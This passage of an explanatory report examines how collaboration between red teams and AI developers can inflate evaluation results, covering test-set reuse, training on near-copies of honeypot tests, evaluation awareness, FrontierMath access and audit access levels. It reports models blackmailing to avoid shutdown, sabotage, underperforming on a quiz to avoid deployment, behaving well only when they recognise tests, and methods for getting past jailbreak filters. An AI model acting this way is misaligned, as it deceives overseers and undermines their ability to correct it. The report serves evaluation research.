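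A safeguards team could do the same with a filter. It would write rules that each refuse a random half of all possible prompts, ask Tern for the attack success rate under each rule, and keep the rules with below-average rates. The combined filter would refuse any prompt that most of the kept rules refuse. It would stop noticeably more than half of Tern's attacks but only about half of anyone else's. Nobody would release such a filter, but a program that tries thousands of filter settings and keeps whatever lowers the attack success rate can exploit the same coincidences without anyone intending it.

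Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how easily this happens in routine work. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled them by coin flip, and held back half of them for testing. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-back half, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

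*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) studies tasks with many possible labels, where overfitting through repeated feedback is harder than with two. An attack either succeeds or fails, so attack sets probably lack that protection.

### Two ways to release less

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which they call Thresholdout. To use it, Tern would split its attacks at random into a practice set, which Larkfield may study freely, and a hidden set. For each new version:

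1. Tern measures the attack success rate on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, Tern returns the practice rate. Larkfield could have worked that out itself, so it learns only that the rate held up.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, Tern returns the hidden rate with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
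5. When the budget runs out, Tern stops answering.

Suppose Larkfield asks m questions and wants every answer to be within τ of the truth, with probability 1 − β. The hidden set then needs a size of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The required number of hidden attacks depends on the number of questions only through logarithms, so Larkfield could ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. But the constants in the proof are very large. For 50 questions, a budget of one and an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.3 million hidden attacks. Dwork and colleagues write that they did not intend those settings for direct use. With looser settings, 10,000 held-back examples were enough to prevent the false 63%.

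Blum and Hardt's method, the *Ladder*, is simpler and needs no practice set. Tern would keep a record of the lowest attack success rate so far. If a new version's rate is lower than the record by more than a fixed step η, Tern announces the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record. Since a rate lies between 0 and 1, the record can fall only about 1/η times. This limits how many different sequences of answers Larkfield could receive, and therefore how many different versions it could write in response. The bound for versions fixed in advance then applies to all of them at once.

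With a well-chosen step, the error in the record is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order √(log k / n). But Larkfield gets no credit for small but real improvements, and no reliable figure for any version that fails to set a record.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also describes a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts that share a test set. If three teams at Larkfield each had their own record and shared their results, the hidden set would need about three times as many attacks as it would for one team.

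The table evaluates the three formulas without their constant factors. These factors differ between columns, so the table indicates how fast the error grows but not how large it is.

| Hidden attacks | Versions tested | Fixed in advance, √(ln k / n) | Ladder, (ln(kn) / n)^(1/3) | Every score released, √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.41 | Over 1 |
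| 10,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

An error of 0.36 is too large to be useful for estimating a rate near 20%. The Ladder's advantage appears with thousands of attacks and thousands of versions, but few red teams have that many attacks.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

These are worst cases. In 2019, two teams with some members in common checked how much harm years of reusing test sets had done in ordinary machine learning, and found very little.

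Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had been tuning their classifiers on for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original cleaning steps. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set (2,000 images) and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set (10,000 images).

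The pattern across models is evidence against overfitting as the cause of this drop. Later models had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so overfitting should have made them lose the most accuracy, but they lost less than earlier models. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.1. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

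Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, allowed a cleaner comparison because it splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. The largest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the two scores typically differed by about one point or less. Finer statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially near the top, but these were also small.

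The exceptions matter more for Larkfield. One contest had a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

Later reviews agree with the general finding. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally moved together across 15 years of contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), written by experienced organisers, says the 2019 results deeply surprised them.

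One possible reason reuse did so little harm is that researchers who only check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves, as Blum and Hardt had suggested. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the limited harm to similarity between models, which is again the effect of correlated errors. But similarity may also do harm. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), an analysis of 129 Kaggle contests, severe drops from public to private scores were about twice as common where the submissions were most alike, though typical contests showed no such difference.

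Deliberate tuning can still do damage. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data in which Lubos Motl's team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Companies have more to gain from a high score than most Kaggle contestants do. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, members of the public type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of their models there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

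To measure how much this helped, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error.

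The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to rely on, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores, and put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the bias fades as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Tern's set of 200 attacks gets no such new data, so if Tern kept running the same set, the winner's lucky 13.6% could stand indefinitely.

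Yang and Chen's reference case of 27 versions needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the versions' errors were correlated. They also examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one version. Larkfield has the same problem with small differences between its versions, even without leakage.

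### Scores, lists and transcripts

How much Larkfield can fit to the hidden attacks depends on what Tern returns. Dwork and colleagues bound this by counting the possible answers. If Tern can return N different answers, Larkfield can respond with at most N different next versions, so the error bound is no worse than for testing N versions fixed in advance. With 200 attacks and 95% confidence, the earlier formula gives the following limits on the error for the next version.

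| What Tern returns each time | Possible answers | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Whether the version met a target | 2 | 10.5 points | 16.3 points |
| The attack success rate | 201 | 15.0 points | 37.7 points |
| The result of each numbered attack | 2²⁰⁰ | 59.6 points | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the actual error will usually be much smaller. A list of numbers is also hard to exploit by itself, because Larkfield's filter can't identify which incoming prompt is attack 37. But if Larkfield has kept its logs, it can match the failures to the prompts.

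Evaluators often return something between a single score and a full list, such as a separate rate for each type of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this feedback can leak far more than a single score does. For each of four collections of language-model tests, they picked two models and submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which of the two should answer each question. They then took a majority vote among the rules that had done well, as in Blum and Hardt's contest.

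The combined system never came first on fresh questions. On the reused questions, it came first in 48.5% of trials when the only feedback was a new record in the overall score. That share rose to 95.2% when the feedback also included each task's score for every rule that no earlier rule had beaten on every task. On one collection, HELM Lite, it rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.

Allouah and Duchi also proved how large a test set must be for reliable reuse under the best possible method of releasing results. With a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, the size grows with √k, even if the evaluator names only the winner. A safety test that reports six types of harm, the share of harmless requests refused and the cost per answer already has eight criteria. But Allouah and Duchi built their rules to exploit the feedback,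 and they leave open how often ordinary development would do so by accident.

Full transcripts contain the attacks themselves, so Larkfield can see how each one works, write variations and build a filter for the whole family. After that, the set is useful only for practice. A developer's logs can reveal the same prompts. On Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues' share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Test questions can also end up in training data, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found publicly available models that reproduce complete questions with their reference answers.

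Overfitting to a hidden attack set may depend on the repair as well as the feedback. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure overfitting by how much you would have to tell an expert, who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set, for them to rebuild the model. A repair as short as "Check the whole conversation instead of the last message" is much less likely to fit the hidden attacks by coincidence than ten thousand filter weights that Larkfield tuned against Tern's scores.

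### Do the reassuring results apply to attacks?

None of these studies of reuse tested an attack set, and there are several reasons to doubt that the reassuring results from image benchmarks and Kaggle apply to attack sets.

Kaggle's public and private examples usually come from a random split of one pool, so the private score fairly estimates performance on further examples from that pool. Tern's attacks come from whatever its staff tend to think of. If Larkfield has overfitted to the first 200, another 200 from Tern would reveal it, but neither batch is much evidence of how Larkfield would do against criminals who work differently. Those criminals will also look for whatever still works after the release, whereas nobody chooses the photographs an image classifier will see in order to make it fail.

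The ImageNet result is reassuring mainly about rankings. The order of the models stayed the same, even though their accuracy dropped by more than ten points. That is enough to choose between two filters, but it is less reassuring if Larkfield has promised to release only when the attack success rate is below 10%.

Attack sets are also much smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and they often contain fewer independent attacks than their size suggests, just as the 4,000 brain recordings came from only seven people. If Tern made its 200 attacks by putting 20 requests into each of ten jailbreak templates, and each template works either for all its requests or for none, the test is closer to ten attacks than to 200. The standard error would then be 12.6 percentage points instead of 2.8.

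A worse score on a fresh set doesn't prove leakage either, since the new attacks may be harder, as the new images were. Larkfield could use Recht and colleagues' check by running all its past versions on the new attacks. If the versions that improved on the old set also improve on the new one, leakage probably explains little of the difference in scores. If the recent gains disappear, Larkfield has been fitting its safeguards to the old attacks.

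Attackers also introduce a selection effect, because red teams tend to keep the attacks that worked. Some of those worked by luck. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, about a third failed. If Tern's set contains only its past successes, the success rate could therefore fall from 100% to about 67% even if Larkfield had repaired nothing. Tern can correct for this by rerunning the set on the old version and using that result as the baseline for measuring the repair.

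## What happens when a model is trained on the evaluator's cases

When Tern returned only scores, Larkfield could fit its safeguards to the hidden attacks only indirectly. Now suppose Tern shares every successful attack, and Larkfield trains its assistant to refuse them all, along with a few thousand variations written by another language model. When Tern reruns its attacks, hardly any succeed.

Training a model on the evaluator's cases is the most direct way collaboration can inflate its score. But training on known failures is also a normal way to repair a model, and the model may really be safer, depending on what it learned.

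### Learning the case, the type or the behaviour

The assistant may have learned only the cases, so that it refuses a request for password-stealing software inside Tern's story about a retired spy but complies when the story is about a schoolteacher. It may have learned the type of case, so that it refuses forbidden requests inside any story but still answers one split into innocent-looking parts. Or it may have learned to withhold help with cyberattacks however someone asks, as Larkfield intended.

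Rerunning the old attacks can't show which of these the assistant learned, because each would produce a low attack success rate. New story attacks would expose an assistant that had learned to resist only the training cases, and attacks of a type absent from the training data would expose one that had learned to resist only story attacks. The assistant might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, in which case any test it recognised would give a reassuring result.

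| What the assistant learned | Old attacks | New attacks of the same type | Attacks of other types | Real misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cases | Low | High | High | High |
| The type of case | Low | Low | High | High, except for that type |
| The intended behaviour | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| To recognise tests | Low | Low | Low | High |

Real models will fall between these rows, and what counts as a "type" is partly a matter of judgement. As with any fresh set, Tern also needs a baseline from the assistant before the training.

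### Training Claude on near-copies of a test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later attempts to fix the problem.

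The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), compares training on near-copies of the dilemmas with training on quite different material. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which finished its initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so that training could not have included accounts of them. The team averaged results across three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for a broader range of misbehaviour.

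The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not chosen the unethical option. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

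Next they changed the answers by giving the model extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation, and the rate fell to about 3%.

In the last dataset, "difficult advice", the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. They ask for help with a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. These are ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model acts on its own with software tools.

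| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots, but training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on the broader assessment, where the model trained on difficult advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

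Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had some of this direct training. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, so Haiku 4.5 and the later Opus 4.5 look the same on it. For Haiku 4.5 the score is weak evidence, because the model had practised on near-copies. It means more for Opus 4.5, which had not. Sonnet 4.5 also blackmailed almost never, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. (These are different models with many other differences in training, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are the cleaner comparison.)

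The advice data worked only with a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the data was still unlike the test. The team also trained models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at blackmail. A large collection of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

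Even the advice data was not fully independent of the honeypots. The team tried many datasets and could see which ones lowered the honeypot score, so some information could have leaked through the scores, as described earlier. The program that produced the advice questions also started from a summary of the behaviour that worried the team, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The broader assessment is therefore better evidence that the advice data taught the intended behaviour, although Anthropic designed and ran that assessment too.

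### From known attacks to unseen ones

Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems such as a particular jailbreak. There is good evidence that it can also stop attacks that were not in the training data.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave defenders one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, and the team retrained a filter on them. Averaged over three chatbots, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new requests that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants that the filter had never seen. The retrained filter blocked few additional harmless prompts.

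Some of those variants were very different from the training cases. For one strategy, the filter was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and then tested on requests in Morse code. For another, it was trained on conversations that lead a model step by step towards a forbidden topic and then tested on the same kind of conversation in encoded form. A different defence in the study, a list of text patterns to block, also did very well on the original strategies but lost much more of its advantage on the variants, apparently because its patterns were more specific to the original cases and captured less of the general type of attack.

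But Morse code is still a kind of code, and every variant tested belonged to a strategy that the filter had been trained on. The variants were also a fixed set and were not adapted to attack the retrained filter.

Other work suggests that defences often generalise within a family of attacks and less reliably beyond it. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a detector trained on one attack that uses the target's internal calculations could recognise another of the same kind, though it did need examples of a similar attack. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out whole types of jailbreak from training. Detection was nearly perfect for three of the held-out types, all from a group called privilege escalation, because other types in that group had stayed in the training data.

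*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports worse results for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Researchers trained the probes on nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth. Their average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many did worse than random guessing.

The most favourable result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts selected parts of the model itself. One version was trained on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among its harmful examples. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for the version trained on plain requests and two families of jailbreak. Versions trained on a single family of jailbreak did slightly better than either. The plain-request version can't have learned jailbreak techniques from its training data, so it seems to have learned something closer to the intended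 behaviour. However, an average can hide one kind of attack that still succeeds, and all the versions scored between 10% and 12% on a measure of needless refusals.

The "difficult advice" experiment fits this pattern. In both studies, the training examples lacked the surface features of the test, so the model could not do well just by recognising them. The similarity is only suggestive, because one study is about refusing requests and the other is about how a model acts when nobody has asked it to do harm.

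### Models that recognise the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil even a test on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share u of the situations it takes for real and a share a of those it takes for tests. If it recognises a share q of the evaluator's tests, the evaluator will measure

(1 − q) × u + q × a.

With u at 10%, a at zero and q at 20%, the measured rate is 8%. If training on the evaluator's cases raises q to 60%, the measured rate falls to 4%, although the model behaves no better in real use.

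Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into this in their 2025 work on anti-scheming training, meant to stop models from acting covertly against their overseers' wishes. They used Apollo's tests on models including OpenAI's o3, which occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. Covert actions may therefore fall after training because the model has become more honest, or because it has become better at spotting tests.

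The partners later investigated when these remarks began during o3's training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post on OpenAI's research blog, examined a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment-test responses in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on capability tests stayed at zero. The training in that stage included no alignment tests, so the increase did not come from training on Apollo's cases.

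*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports a similar result for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being tested.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it might be graded or monitored. They compared o3 near the end of the capabilities stage with the released model, which had also been through alignment training. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. They can't yet tell whether o3 learned to act well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders. In an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

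Awareness does not always make a model look better. In a third scenario, o3 learned that a high score on a quiz would keep it from being deployed. Between the two versions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share of responses in which o3 misbehaved rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that routine fixes could make this worse. When developers catch misbehaviour in use, they turn it into new tests and improve the model until it passes. A model that misbehaves only when it correctly believes nobody is watching could continue to do so through many rounds of this process.

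Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have had both problems at once. Alexa Pan argues on the Alignment Forum that the model looked better behaved than Sonnet 4 in alignment tests because it was much more likely to recognise them as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the honeypots. A model could plausibly learn to recognise invented dilemmas by training on thousands of them, though o3 became more aware of tests without such training.

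It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts results in general. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those where it didn't. But more obvious hazards may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model decided that it was in a simulated test and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

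Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested is a poor measure of its awareness of tests. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 may be less aware of tests, or its output may mention them less often. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that they barely agreed.

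*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. An evaluator that tests only the finished model has little evidence for a verdict in such a case. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators working inside a developer check alignment throughout a model's lifecycle, which could at least show when the model's awareness of being tested appeared.

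### FrontierMath

Anthropic's researchers knew which models had trained on near-copies of their test. Outsiders usually have to guess, as they did with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. FrontierMath measures ability, so a leak would make a model look more capable rather than safer, but the measurement problem is the same.

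Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch AI got that permission only after announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and at first it did not disclose who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the agreement, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying.

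Epoch AI also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, it could have used the problems in other ways, for example to choose between versions of a model.

OpenAI kept its access after the disclosure. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the hardest problems, discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Readers could now ask whether OpenAI's models did better on the problems the company could see.

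Epoch AI has published that comparison for several models. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro did much better on the hidden problems and that Epoch AI saw no evidence of overfitting. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives results for a later model.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 (hardest) | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
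| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row suggests an advantage from access, and the difference is not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance because the held-out set is small. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, which leaves 53 held out. The standard error of the ten-point gap is therefore about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems, but not the solutions, so they are not strictly sealed.

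GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher on the held-out Tier 4 problems, by a gap that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two groups of problems were equally hard. The held-out problems are probably easier for these models, which could hide a benefit from OpenAI's access to the other group. Epoch AI could check by running another company's models, which have had access to neither group, to measure how much of the gap comes from difficulty alone. If OpenAI's scores rose less on the held-out problems than the other company's did, access would be a likely explanation.

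Mistakes in the benchmark can also help show whether a model has seen the answers. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a model had given an official answer that later turned out to be wrong, it might well have seen that answer. The match would not be proof, because a model and a problem's author can make the same plausible mistake.

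## What attackers and defenders gain from working closely

Larkfield could rule out leakage and training on the test by staying away from Tern until the final measurement. But Tern would then attack an assistant it knew little about, and Larkfield would learn of weaknesses too late to repair them before release. Working together makes the test harder, because an attacker who knows the defence finds more weaknesses, and it lets Larkfield repair them sooner.

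### What an evaluator can do with more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators need to see more than a customer can, and distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The answers to its own prompts | Test sets, handwritten attacks, automated trial and error |
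| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Attacks computed from the model's internal calculations, study of how it works, training that brings out hidden abilities |
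| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the results of internal tests | Checks on the developer's methods, and tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own |

Their argument starts from the fact that one harmful answer proves a model can give harmful answers, but no finite number of harmless ones proves that it can't, unless the evaluator makes further assumptions. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on which prompts the evaluator thinks of.

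White-box access partly solves this problem. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With prompts alone, the auditor can only compare the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor try to train a classifier that identifies the user's stated politics from the model's internal activity. If that proves impossible, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally, so it is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them.

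An evaluator with white-box access can also alter the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for a prompt. This lets the evaluator produce any pattern of activity that a user's prompt could, along with many that no prompt could. A model that withstands such an attack should also withstand attacks that use prompts, provided that the evaluator searched well.

Much of the evidence for white-box attacks comes from image classifiers, where an attacker can use the model's own calculations to find which pixels to change. This is harder with text, because words can't change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the best attacks on language models involve people writing prompts. They also report that people found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by building them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. An attacker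 can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box access to a closed model without having it.

Some auditors think the case for deeper access is overstated. In the blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, whose company does this kind of auditing, calls the paper a weird result of academics writing about things that mostly happen outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that black-box results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice.

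Tern can respect both positions by using inside access to look for attacks, then checking through the ordinary customer interface whether they work on the version Larkfield will release. If Larkfield's filters would stop an attack, its success on the bare model shows little about what users can do.

### Attacking one safeguard at a time

Access to separate parts of a system can save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose Larkfield's assistant sits behind two filters, and a random change of wording has a 5% chance of getting past each. If Tern sees only whether the whole attack succeeded, it needs about 400 attempts on average (1 / 0.05²). If Tern can test each filter separately, it needs about 20 attempts for each, or 40 in total. With three filters, the figures are 8,000 and 60. This assumes that the filters fail independently and that Tern can combine the wordings that beat each one, which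 won't always be possible.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given government testers this kind of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes set-ups ranging from unprotected models to fully protected ones. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also showed them the scores its filters gave each attempt, so they could tell which failed attempts had come close to working.

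According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company switched off selected safeguards so that UK AISI could probe the others. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts and let UK AISI read the reasoning of the AI model that monitors conversations for misuse.

These conditions affect what the results mean. In the example, an outsider would need 400 attempts to match Tern's 40, and might lose their account long before that. OpenAI writes that UK AISI found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find without the same access and expertise. But OpenAI could still estimate the risk from real attackers, because it knew how often UK AISI's attempts had triggered its moderation system. Towards the end of the work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and it triggered many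 flags while developing them. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker who did the same. Casper and colleagues want audits to disclose the auditors' access and methods because readers can't interpret the results without that information.

OpenAI's comparison with malicious users is a judgement, because OpenAI did not give a second team the same hours without the special access. Jain and colleagues' memory experiment held the number of attempts equal, but it tested what attackers learn from their own attempts rather than from what a defender tells them. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack with knowledge of the defence, and it did no better than the standard one. There is good reason to expect access to help, but little evidence of how much.

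Developers can also strengthen a test by learning about the attacks. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early METR evaluation of what Anthropic's models could do. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach, because its own staff knew best how to get the most out of the models. The evaluation tested ability, so honest help from the developer would have made the models look more dangerous.

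The same knowledge would let a less honest developer fit the model to the test cases, as Casper and colleagues also warn. They suggest that auditors request specific technical help and that developers answer in good faith. For instance, Larkfield's engineers could show Tern how to connect the assistant to new tools without learning which attacks Tern planned to run.

### Looking at the training run

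Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that an evaluator who sees only the finished model may be too late to detect scheming. A finished model can hide its scheming only if it picks the right moments to scheme and nobody can follow its reasoning. Apollo Research thinks an earlier version might have shown visible signs of scheming that further training then removed.

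It therefore recommends that outsiders test intermediate versions of a model, inspect its training data, and review a record of what the developer noticed during training and how the developer responded. The work on o3 supports testing intermediate versions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could trace o3's remarks about being tested to a particular stage of training only because they had versions from that stage.

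Suppose Larkfield notices alarming statements in its assistant's written reasoning and adds training examples with more reassuring reasoning. Each such repair may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that after many rounds, the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model not to write down alarming thoughts. The record of decisions can show how many rounds there were, which someone who tests only the final version can't tell.

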